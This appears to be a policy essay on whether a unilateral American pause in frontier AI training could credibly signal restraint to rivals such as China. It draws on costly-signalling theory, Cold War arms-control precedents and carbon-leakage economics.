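Yoder and Haynes also tested the two-round game on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, playing for small sums of money. Higher stakes made cooperation more informative. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much as the second. Benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But when players began with one-third trust, close to the 30% in the example above, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at those stakes. If governments behave like these students, a calculation like the one that gave 63%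 will overstate what a pause achieves.

Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli Knesset and found that these signals affected how the politicians judged another state's resolve. But resolve is willingness to fight, and Yoder argues that states find it systematically harder to convince others that their aims are peaceful.

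### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that two further kinds of cost are possible. A state can incur a cost when it sends the signal or later, and the final cost may or may not depend on whether the state keeps its word. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

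Quek's examples are mostly military. Building a nuclear base in an allied country is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. A bomb shelter is a reducible cost, because the government pays for it in advance but recovers some of the value if it goes to war as threatened. In a pause, a country keeps its promise by continuing not to train, so the costs can be classified roughly as follows.

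| Cost of the pause | Kind | When the state pays | Effect of breaking the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of lead lost | Sunk | As the months pass | None on months already lost |
| Revenue forgone each quarter | Installment | Throughout the pause | None, if the state is truly committed to paying |
| Training capacity dismantled or converted | Reducible | At the start | The state forfeits what it would have recovered |
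| Reputation staked on a public promise | Tied hands | Only after a breach | The state pays the whole cost |

The United States would lose its lead gradually during a pause, and would have lost nothing on the day the pause became law. A rival that waits half a year will therefore have much better evidence that the restraint is real than one that responds in the first week.

Lost revenue is a weaker signal than it looks, because during a ban on training, companies could still sell the use of existing models and would save the expense of new training runs. They would lose the extra income from better models, but a foreign government would have to estimate that amount. Quek also warns that the sender can stop paying some installment costs. A law that Congress can repeal next year has this weakness, so something else would have to tie the government's hands.

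Converting a training cluster to other work costs money immediately. If that work earns income, the state recovers part of the cost for as long as it keeps the pause, and it would have to convert the cluster back to break the pause. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) describes a similar effect in mobilisation, which costs money whatever happens and also changes the odds in a war. Dismantling capacity likewise costs money and changes what a state can do next. Destroying the chips would make the cost unrecoverable, but would also make a breach slower and more expensive.

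Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely the first country was to carry out the threat. High costs made the threat more credible for all four kinds, but low costs made a difference only if they were reducible. This modestly supports building a pause around capacity that the state converts at its own expense, though the subjects were members of the public judging threats, and promises of restraint may work differently.

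### Why an exploiter would pay

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to threaten their survival. Such an advantage would mean lasting dominance over every other country. If the United States were about to gain it, adversaries might attack first to prevent this, as Katzke and Futerman also warned.

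Sunk costs can't signal restraint in this situation. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 5, and dominating its adversary would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is Patell and Guest's.) A restrained government would spend up to 5 on a gesture that averts the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 15, because the gesture both averts the war and clears the way to domination. An adversary therefore can't take the gesture as evidence of restraint. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

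Tied hands and reducible costs have a better chance because they can change what an aggressive government wants to do later. If exploiting the advantage brought a penalty of at least 10, even an aggressive government would leave it unused. Both kinds of government could then make the promise, and the adversary would be safe without knowing which kind it faced. Patell and Guest find that a promise can reveal the government's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive government would rather fight at once than have a decisive advantage and not use it.

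Nobody knows how to arrange a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. Other countries usually punish a cheating state in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings.

They call part of the difficulty the power-shift problem. A promise made today has to hold in a future where the state that made it is far stronger. If AI makes the United States enormously rich, a deposit that looks huge now might be trivial by then. Yoder finds the same problem in reassurance generally. A rising state may cooperate only because others can still constrain it, so its good conduct now is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

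The type-shift problem is that the government may be sincere when it makes the promise, then lose an election or develop new ambitions as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest show that an adversary refrains from attacking only if the probability of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the adversary attacks when it sees more than a 10% chance of a change, even if it fully believes the present government.

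One remedy they discuss would place American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, where American companies could use them remotely but would lose them if the United States broke its word. They call this and similar remedies speculative. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it against them. Adversaries with such doubts need much less reassurance.

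### Which of these results apply to a pause

Patell and Guest study promises about how to *use* dominant AI. They explicitly exclude the option of not building it, which is the aim of a pause while it lasts, and this changes some of their results.

The argument against sunk costs applies only partly to a pause, because it assumes a game in which a government that sends no signal gets a war, which even an aggressive government badly wants to avoid. A government considering a pause can usually keep racing instead. Suppose an insincere state values domination at 10 and has a 60% chance of achieving it by racing, but only a 30% chance after a long pause. Pausing lowers its expected payoff from 6 to 3, a loss that a sincere state doesn't suffer. Unlike spending money on a gesture, a long pause reduces an aggressive state's chance of domination.

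That holds only if the rival doesn't pause too. In the earlier example of a six-month pause by a country eight months ahead, a follower that also stopped would leave the lead at eight months, and an insincere leader would have lost little except revenue. The matching restraint that a pause is supposed to invite would therefore reduce what an insincere leader loses by pausing. The abstract of *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes this problem in general terms. A state that readily reciprocates gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. If it reciprocates less readily, it gets more credible signals but misses out on short-term cooperation with hostile states.

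The power-shift problem is milder during a pause, because the pausing state isn't gaining the power that would make its present promises meaningless, but the problem returns when training resumes. The pause also creates a similar problem in reverse. If China kept catching up while the United States paused, China would be the rising state. If China then offered to stop, Washington would have reason to ask whether China would keep its word once it was ahead.

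A later president or Congress could end any pause that rests on an ordinary statute, so a rival can't assume that American restraint will last. But repealing the law wouldn't recover the months lost to the pause. If the new government also had to rebuild clusters that its predecessor had dismantled, the rival would have some time to respond. Until the clusters were rebuilt, the rival could rely on the limits of American capability and wouldn't need to trust American intentions.

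A pause reassures a rival more by making domination slower and harder for whoever is in power than by the money and effort the government gives up. The popular case for a pause as a signal relies on that sacrifice, which is weak evidence because a government with bad intentions might make it too. A pause can reassure the rival only if the rival can check that training has really stopped.

### What an outsider can see

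A foreign government could read the statute, follow any prosecutions and notice that no new American models were appearing. It would have a much harder time establishing what the chips in American data centres were computing, and a ban on frontier training would leave them running existing models for customers. Six months without a new model could mean a real halt, a secret programme or a series of disappointing training runs.

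Brookings and the Mint article disagree about whether a company could hide a large training run from the authorities. China would have a harder time detecting one, because the evader it would fear most is the American government, which could secretly exempt a military project. China would probably worry about the companies too, since Chinese military researchers have seen private firms' capabilities as an extension of the American state's, according to work that Patell and Guest quote.

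Patell and Guest divide verification into two tasks, both of which apply to a pause. Inspectors would have to confirm facts about known AI systems, in this case that nobody is training them further. They would also have to confirm that no other advanced systems exist, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the whole country to rule out secret data centres. Patell and Guest call the technology for examining known systems "relatively nascent" and say the tracking could be invasive.

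Secrecy weakens the signal because it makes a pause easier to fake. An insincere state that can train in secret loses little of its lead by pausing in public, so it will pause more often. If it paused 80% of the time, as often as a sincere state, the rival's confidence that the state is sincere would stay at 30%.

Inspections can restore some of the lost information. In the case where domestic pressure left the rival only 36% confident, suppose that every insincere state that pauses also trains in secret. If an inspection has a 50% chance of finding a secret programme, a clean result raises the rival's confidence to about 53%, and a second, independent clean result raises it to about 70%. In this example, the two inspections raise the rival's confidence far more than the pause did.

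A state's willingness to admit inspectors is itself some evidence of restraint, since a state with something to hide has more to lose from inspection. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of costly signals in AI by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres as installment costs. It also warns of a tension between openness and security. Inspectors who could confirm that a laboratory had stopped training might also learn how it trains, and a leading state that has just given up months of its lead will be especially reluctant to reveal its methods.

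CSET also warns that signals can be noisy, because private companies do much of the innovation in AI and their interests may differ from their government's. Consistent messages from officials and company leaders make a commitment more credible, but a foreign government may still misread them if it lacks the context. An American pause would send a noisy signal if its sponsors presented it as an offer to China while cabinet members called it a chance to regroup and beat China, and companies lobbied to end it early.

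The measures that are easiest to observe may not limit capability the most. A foreign government can verify that a building site is empty far more easily than that a training programme is idle, but a ban on construction lets training continue on existing clusters. Dismantling those clusters in front of foreign inspectors would be visible and would limit capability, but it would also be the hardest step to reverse if the rival didn't respond.

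## Unilateral restraint in arms control: when it was returned and when it was not

Governments have several times stopped testing or deploying a weapon before their rival promised anything in return. Sometimes the rival did the same, and sometimes it carried on or cheated. These cases are the closest historical evidence on how a great power responds to restraint it didn't negotiate, though they can't show what China would do about AI.

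### Osgood's proposal

In October 1961 Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, told a Harvard disarmament group that the arms race gave some grounds for hope. He said every Cold War move produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). Powers used to matching each other's threats might also match restraint.

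Osgood's book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) set out a strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state makes a small concession without negotiating for it, invites its rival to reciprocate, and makes a larger concession if the rival does. *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of Osgood's rules. The state should announce each step before taking it and present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It should take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates, but keep each initiative going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing at first. The steps should be sincere, should cover science, trade and law as well as weapons, and should be hard for the rival to predict.

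Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step also had to be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact, yet large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. Osgood wanted the United States to keep its nuclear retaliatory force throughout. By 1980 he had a list of ten criteria, which, according to the nonproliferation researcher Bidgood, put much more weight on protecting a state if its rival defected.

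GRIT is therefore very different from unilateral disarmament, which the sociologist Horowitz's 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* defined as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment whatever the opponent does. Horowitz thought an initiative was genuine only if it came with no demand for reciprocal action. Osgood's rules allow an invitation to reciprocate, but a suspicious rival might miss the fine distinction between an invitation and a demand.

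An American ban on all frontier training would break several of these rules. It would begin with the largest possible step, leaving nothing bigger to offer in return for a Chinese response. Congress would debate it for months, so it would not come as a surprise. It might also last long enough to endanger the American lead, whereas Osgood wanted steps that a state could reverse without losing much. A short halt to only the largest training runs would follow his rules more closely.

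A state with bad intentions can also take small steps, since it risks little by doing so. Osgood's answer was to make each step larger than the last. But the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood quotes, objects that nothing in GRIT guarantees that a state which behaved well on small matters will keep doing so when the stakes and the temptation to cheat are greater. This objection is especially serious for AI, because in the RAND report's repeated game, restraint was hardest to sustain near the end, when somebody was about to build AGI.

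### Laboratory games and diplomatic records

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experimental evidence on GRIT in 1978 and found support for its main parts. In a typical experiment, a volunteer played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The partner might first compete, to create distrust, and then send notes announcing that it would cooperate in the next round, and do so. Volunteers cooperated more when the partner announced its cooperation and kept its word. In an experiment Lindskold published with Michael Collins the same year, this approach also did better than tit-for-tat, in which the partner copies the volunteer's last move. Volunteers were less likely to exploit partners that kept the power to punish.

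These games make reciprocity easier than it is between states. A player learns after every round whether the partner kept its promise, and a betrayed player loses a few points and can retaliate at once. A government that stops training AI models gets much slower and poorer information about its rival, and could permanently lose an advantage.

*Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed both experiments and studies of real states. Both indicated that general reciprocity usually works if the state also makes unilateral gestures to break out of mutual competition. So the evidence supports opening with a gesture and then responding to what the rival does. It gives less support to continuing restraint indefinitely when the rival does not return it.

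The most ambitious statistical test is Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990), which covers relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onwards. It uses three collections of events data, in which researchers score reported acts between countries by how friendly or hostile they are. Its method, vector autoregression, estimates how each country's behaviour depends on its own past behaviour (policy inertia) and on the past behaviour of the others (reciprocity).

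A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose that each month a country repeats 60% of its own previous behaviour and adds 20% of its rival's. If one country makes a single gesture worth 10 points, the rival's improvement is 2 points the next month and 2.4 the month after, and then it fades. If the first country instead keeps its behaviour at 10 points every month, the rival's improvement grows towards 5. When bureaucracies are slow to change, a lack of response in the first few weeks means little, which supports Osgood's rule about persistence.

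Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In a 1991 follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, they corrected for flaws in earlier studies and described the behaviour of all three powers as a fairly stable mixture of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. They also found that relations between any two of the powers affected the third, in ways that varied by pair.

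The fact that China reciprocated at all is relevant, but events data measure the general tone of relations, and a country can answer a friendly speech with another without giving up any weapons. Only particular cases can show whether rivals return military restraint.

### Three halts to nuclear testing

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries continued their planned tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union, which had since resumed testing, continued into the first days of November. All three countries then stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections.

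The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, but would give notice before testing again. On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing its decision to resume, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 explosions in about two months. One of them, at roughly 50 megatons, remains the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing it while still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the series began and atmospheric testing the following April.

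Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, blamed his decision to resume nuclear testing on international tension, which was high because of the crisis over Berlin. France, an American ally, had also tested its first bomb during the halt. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons and had new designs to test, so the halt became a greater disadvantage over time. The Soviet Union did return restraint for longer than most proposed AI pauses would last, but then resumed testing without warning. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

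Fifteen months later Kennedy offered one anyway, but only for tests that outsiders could detect. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

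In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world trial of the theory behind GRIT. The Belfer Center article describes other reciprocal steps that followed, including cuts in defence budgets, in front-line troops in Central Europe and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. Etzioni argues that the process stalled that autumn partly because of its own success. The Soviet Union had begun to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to either answer them or spoil the new mood. West Germany was objecting, an election year was approaching, and the administration worried that public hopes were too high. Bunn replies that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson.

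The events of 1963 are a problematic trial of GRIT, partly because it is unclear whether Kennedy meant them as one. Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found two references to it in the lists of Kennedy's papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy's intent matters more for whether to call the episode a trial of GRIT than for its result, since the Soviet Union could respond to the halt without knowing the theory behind it.

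The larger problem is that Khrushchev had other reasons to act. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the treaty to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier and to Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Kennedy said in the speech announcing the halt that the two sides had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow, so the halt can't have caused them. Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union had been the first to urge a test ban.

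In August 1962 Moscow rejected a test ban that exempted underground tests, but in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted one. According to a Hoover Institution history, one reason the two sides had failed to agree on the exemption was that Moscow thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. Kennedy's speech may have helped persuade Khrushchev that the Americans were serious, but the missile crisis and his growing quarrel with China could explain the change without it.

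Kennedy gave up little, because the United States had carried out no atmospheric tests since November 1962 and could keep testing underground. It conducted most of its Cold War tests there after the treaty. Clinton St. Quarterly observes that neither side made a concession that ruled out future options.

Mikhail Gorbachev began a broader halt, covering all Soviet nuclear tests, on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times over more than 18 months, broadly in line with Osgood's rule on persistence. The United States did not join and carried out more than 20 tests in that time. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

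The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had hurried through its own tests before stopping, that nobody could fully verify a ban, and that the United States still needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. Doubts about verification can't have been the whole reason, because the United States kept testing even after Gorbachev let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in 1986.

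Gorbachev's motives also gave Washington room for doubt. Nogee argued in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy* that Gorbachev saw an arms agreement as essential to his reforms at home and was willing to make real concessions to get one. An American official could accept that and still conclude that the Soviet Union was stopping out of economic weakness and would offer more if the United States waited.

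In December 1987, ten months after Soviet testing resumed, the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. By then Gorbachev had moved towards American positions on those missiles, on deep cuts in strategic weapons and on research into missile defence. The test halt may have improved the atmosphere for these negotiations, but his concessions explain the treaty more directly. The United States gave nothing in return on testing at the time.

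### Two promises that nobody could inspect

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, roughly 2,000 warheads, and withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an agreement. Eight days later Gorbachev promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, land mines and warheads for short-range missiles, to remove short-range weapons from Soviet ships, and to stop nuclear testing for a year. Boris Yeltsin repeated and extended these promises for Russia in January 1992.

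This is the largest case of returned restraint in the group, and it happened without a treaty or an inspection system. Bidgood counts it, along with Kennedy's, as an instance of GRIT. But Bush's announcement mainly let each side do quickly what it already had strong reasons of its own to do. The armies that these weapons were supposed to stop were leaving Central Europe. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both leaders worry about who would control thousands of small, portable warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. Treaties took years to negotiate, and the country might not last that long.

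American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all its promises, and without inspections, outsiders had no reliable count of Russian short-range warheads before or after the cuts. The United States could tolerate this uncertainty because a few thousand hidden warheads would not have changed the balance between two countries that could already destroy each other.

After Gorbachev's one-year halt to nuclear testing, Congress passed a nine-month halt to American testing in 1992, over the objections of the Bush administration, and President Clinton later extended it. The United States had rejected almost the same offer in 1985, and the difference by 1992 was that it wanted new nuclear weapons less. The episode also shows that a legislature can impose restraint on a reluctant executive, which a statutory AI pause might require.

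China did not join in and kept testing until 29 July 1996, then announced a halt and signed the new treaty banning all nuclear tests that September. It was the smallest and least advanced of the nuclear powers that had signed up to the talks, and it appears to have finished the tests it needed before it stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's follower similarly races until it has caught up and only then restrains itself. The resemblance is partial, because China stopped far short of American levels and international pressure for the treaty probably influenced the date. The United States could tolerate four years of Chinese tests because they did not threaten its enormous advantage in weapons.

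Restraint on biological weapons had a worse outcome. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union matched the American restraint formally, but not in practice.

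The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company and employed many thousands of people to develop weapons. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme earlier.

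Nixon's government thought it gave up little by renouncing germ weapons. Officials considered them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that American research would show poorer states how to make them. The Soviet military saw more value in them, and some Soviet scientists did not believe the United States had given them up. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme more carefully, when in fact the United States had gone to considerable trouble to end it.

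Nobody can say how much this disbelief mattered. The Soviet Union might have built Biopreparat even with proof of American compliance, because a secret monopoly on a weapon can be more attractive than matching a rival's arsenal. If so, better evidence of American restraint would have encouraged the programme.

### The satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and urged other countries to do the same. More than 30 did, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against it.

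Most of the countries that joined the pledge had never tested an anti-satellite weapon and had no plans to, so they gave up almost nothing. China and Russia, whose restraint would have mattered most, objected that the pledge left the United States free to keep and develop such weapons. Their objection had merit, because the United States had destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and could go on improving the technology with tests that created no debris. It also relied on satellites more heavily than its rivals, so it had the most to gain if everyone stopped destroying them.

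A country can refuse to sign a pledge and still show restraint. China drew heavy criticism for a test in 2007 that left thousands of pieces of debris, and its known tests since then have avoided creating long-lasting debris in orbit. This change came years before the American pledge, so the pledge can't have caused it. China appears to have had its own reasons for avoiding debris and for declining a commitment that Washington had written.

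### Why some rivals responded

The table compares the cases on five points. The entries are judgements, and historians would dispute some of them.

| Initiative and result | Military value given up | Did the rival already want to stop? | Could outsiders see compliance? | How fast could the state reverse it? | Who was ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958–61: returned, then broken | Considerable | Only for a time | Yes in the atmosphere, not always underground | Months | United States |
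| Kennedy's halt, 1963: returned | Little | Largely | Yes | Months | United States |
| Biological weapons, 1969: returned on paper | Little, in American eyes | No | No | Years, once stocks were gone | Probably the United States |
| Gorbachev's halt, 1985–87: not returned | Considerable | No | Mostly | Weeks or months | Neither by much |
| Short-range warheads, 1991: returned | Little by then | Yes | Only in part | Slowly, once warheads were gone | United States overall |
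| Satellite pledge, 2022: joined by allies, not rivals | Little | Not on these terms | Yes | At once | United States |

The rival's existing preferences explain the results better than anything else in the table. In 1963 and 1991, Moscow had its own reasons to cut back, and an American initiative gave it an occasion to do so. In 1985, Washington wanted to keep testing and did so. The clearest comparison is the Soviet test halt, which the United States rejected in the 1980s and matched in the 1990s.

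This explanation has a weakness, because it is easy to conclude afterwards that a state that stopped must have wanted to. For 1963, earlier Soviet proposals and the plans for talks in Moscow provide some independent evidence, but the rejection of August 1962 counts against it. Khrushchev seems to have wanted some kind of ban, but it took a crisis, and perhaps a speech, to get him to accept this one. A unilateral step could speed up a decision or settle doubts about sincerity, but none of these cases shows it persuading a determined competitor to cooperate.

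The size of the sacrifice does not explain much. Kennedy gave up little and received a treaty, while Gorbachev gave up more and received nothing on testing. If signals worked simply because of the size of the sacrifice, these results should have been reversed. The American sacrifice in 1991 was also not especially large by the standards of the time. None of the six cases involved a leading state giving up a weapon that it expected to decide the contest with its rival, so they do not directly test the sacrifice that supporters of an AI pause have in mind.

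How easily compliance could be observed had less effect on whether a rival responded than on whether its response was genuine. The Soviet Union responded to Bush within days although neither side could count the other's warheads, while China and Russia rejected a pledge that anyone with a good radar could check. But the worst deception involved biological weapons, where compliance was hardest to observe. During the 1958 testing halt, the United States had no warning of Soviet preparations to resume, though everybody could detect the explosions. Detecting a breach is of limited use if the rival can do months of work beforehand.

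These cases give little support to Osgood's preference for reversible steps. The satellite pledge was the easiest to reverse, and neither rival matched it. In 1991 the United States promised to destroy weapons, a step harder to reverse, and the Soviet Union did the same. Reversibility did more to protect the state that stopped than to persuade the other side. After the 1963 treaty, for instance, the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union broke the agreement.

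Being ahead seems to have made it easier for states to move first, and the United States began both initiatives that its rival reciprocated. The biological and satellite cases show that a leader's restraint can also fail. A follower has less reason to accept mutual restraint if it would lock in its disadvantage, which probably contributed to the Soviet breach in 1961. Yet in 1963 Khrushchev accepted a treaty that still allowed the kind of testing where he thought the West had an advantage, so a follower will sometimes accept unequal terms if it wants the rest of the agreement enough.

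Six well-known cases can't give a success rate, because historians remember dramatic offers and may overlook small gestures that rivals quietly matched or ignored. Each of the two successes followed a frightening crisis and involved leaders who were already negotiating.

### How an AI pause compares

An American pause in frontier training would resemble Kennedy's halt in that the United States would be stopping while ahead. But Kennedy kept underground testing, which was enough to continue developing new weapons. A pause with a similar exception, such as allowing companies to train in secret or to improve models by any method except large training runs, would give up much less but would also do less to reduce the danger. To do more, the law would have to stop the main way AI advances, and none of the six cases offers a good parallel for that.

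Biological weapons are the nearest parallel for verification, because fermenters, like data centres, have both permitted and forbidden uses. Frontier training may be easier to detect than germ weapons, since it needs so many chips. But the two lessons from Biopreparat still apply to an AI pause. China might doubt a genuine pause, and it might promise to match one while continuing to train frontier models in laboratories that looked civilian.

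An AI pause would be easy to reverse if companies kept their chips and staff, but the lost time would matter more than it did in the nuclear cases. During a test halt, a country kept thousands of working warheads that deterred an attack just as well a year later. That is why the United States could maintain its halt while China tested until 1996. An AI model ages faster because it loses its advantage when a rival releases a better one, even though it still works. A large enough nuclear arsenal provided security, but it is doubtful that a fixed level of AI capability could do the same while a rival's kept rising.

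The deepest difference is commercial. Nuclear tests were not a product, so when Kennedy stopped them, no American company lost customers to a Soviet competitor, and the public gained protection from radioactive fallout. Frontier AI models earn money and do useful work, so a pause would hurt companies, investors and users, who would press the government to end it. Horowitz described a milder version of this problem in 1965, warning that unilateral initiatives would frighten factory workers whose livelihoods depended on arms production, and that advocates were naive to expect the labour movement's support. AI companies and their investors could resist much more strongly, and a rival would have to consider this when judging how long a pause would last.

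Commercial incentives also weaken the mechanism GRIT relies on. Osgood thought fear and mistrust kept the arms race going, so reassurance could slow it. A Chinese government that fully believed in American restraint would still have reasons to let its AI companies continue, because better models would help them win customers and raise productivity at home. China would give up income by matching an American pause, whereas Soviet leaders saved money by matching Bush's cuts in 1991.

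Governments also owned the weapons in all six cases, and the people who designed them could not take their work to the other side without committing treason. A pause on AI training would restrain private companies whose money, staff and customers can legally cross borders. A rival that kept training might therefore attract some of these in addition to making its own progress, which was the only way a rival could gain ground in the arms-control cases.

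## Leakage: what it means and how large it has been in other fields

Economists have studied the movement of restricted activity across borders most closely in climate policy. If a country makes its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, some production may move abroad and take its emissions with it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's panel of climate scientists, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for any activity that a country restricts:

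Leakage rate = (rise in the activity abroad caused by the rule) ÷ (fall in the activity at home caused by the rule)

Both changes are differences from what would have happened without the rule. A later IPCC definition, reproduced in the *leakage effect* glossary entry of the intergovernmental biodiversity panel (IPBES), makes this explicit by measuring reductions "relative to a baseline". In practice, most of the difficulty comes from the baseline, because nobody can observe it.

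Suppose, with invented numbers, that next year American companies would have used 100 units of compute for frontier training and foreign companies 50. A rule slowing American training cuts domestic use to 40 units and causes foreign use to rise to 65. The 15 units added abroad are 25% of the 60 removed at home, so the leakage rate is 25%, and the world total still falls by 45. If foreign use rose to 110 units, the rate would be 100% and the rule would only have moved training abroad. If it rose to 125, the rate would be 125%, and the world would do more frontier training than if the United States had done nothing.

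The rate can also be negative. If foreign use fell to 44 units because of the American slowdown, the rate would be −10%. *Leakage*, from the UN forest programme UN-REDD, mentions a benign kind of leakage, in which people outside a protected area copy its good practices. Reciprocity in AI would be leakage of this kind, so the two sides of the debate about a pause disagree over whether the leakage rate would be positive or negative.

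The formula is less informative for AI than for carbon, because the effects of training a frontier model depend greatly on who trains it, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. The formula counts ten units of compute that move to Britain the same as ten that move to China, though only the move to China helps China catch up. The rate also depends on whether one counts compute, researchers, money or capability.

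### How AI activity could leak

There are at least five channels:

- Companies could train models in foreign data centres that they build or rent.
- Researchers could take jobs in countries where frontier training is still legal.
- Investors could move their money from American laboratories to foreign ones.
- Customers could switch to foreign models, and their payments would help to fund the next training runs abroad.
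- Knowledge of how to train frontier models could spread faster, for instance through departing staff.

The knowledge channel can also work in reverse. A follower may learn from the leader's newest models, for example by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If the leader stops producing new models, the follower has less to learn from and may slow down.

Carbon can leak without any company moving. The IPCC report explains that when some countries burn less fossil fuel, the price falls and other countries burn more. Chips would be the AI counterpart to fuel. If American companies bought fewer chips, foreign companies could buy more, or buy them more cheaply, unless export controls (legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or technology to named countries) stopped the sales.

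### Losing a lead without any leakage

Leakage accounts for only part of what a pause does to a lead. Suppose leader and follower normally advance at the same pace, so that without a pause the lead would stay constant. A complete halt of T months costs the leader T months of progress. The follower makes its usual T months of progress, plus whatever leaks to it. If the leakage rate to that follower is L, then

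Relative loss = T × (1 + L)

The table applies this to the earlier example of a leader that is eight months ahead and pauses for six.

| Follower's progress during the pause | Leakage rate | Lead when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| None (it stops too) | −100% | 8 months |
| 3 months | −50% | 5 months |
| 6 months (its usual pace) | 0% | 2 months |
| 8 months | 33% | None |
| 12 months | 100% | Follower is 4 months ahead |

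Even if leakage were 33%, a large diversion of talent and money, a government that blocked every channel listed above would save only two of the eight months lost. New export controls might slow the follower's usual progress, but a government can impose them without a pause.

Critics often confuse leakage with relative loss because both can end with a rival taking the lead. If a Chinese company released the world's best model a year into an American pause, many people would say that the pause had driven AI development to China. That might be true, but the company might also have released the same model on the same day without the pause. The difference hardly matters to critics who only want to show that pausing is dangerous, since the lead is lost either way. It matters for the design of a pause because leakage and relative loss have different remedies.

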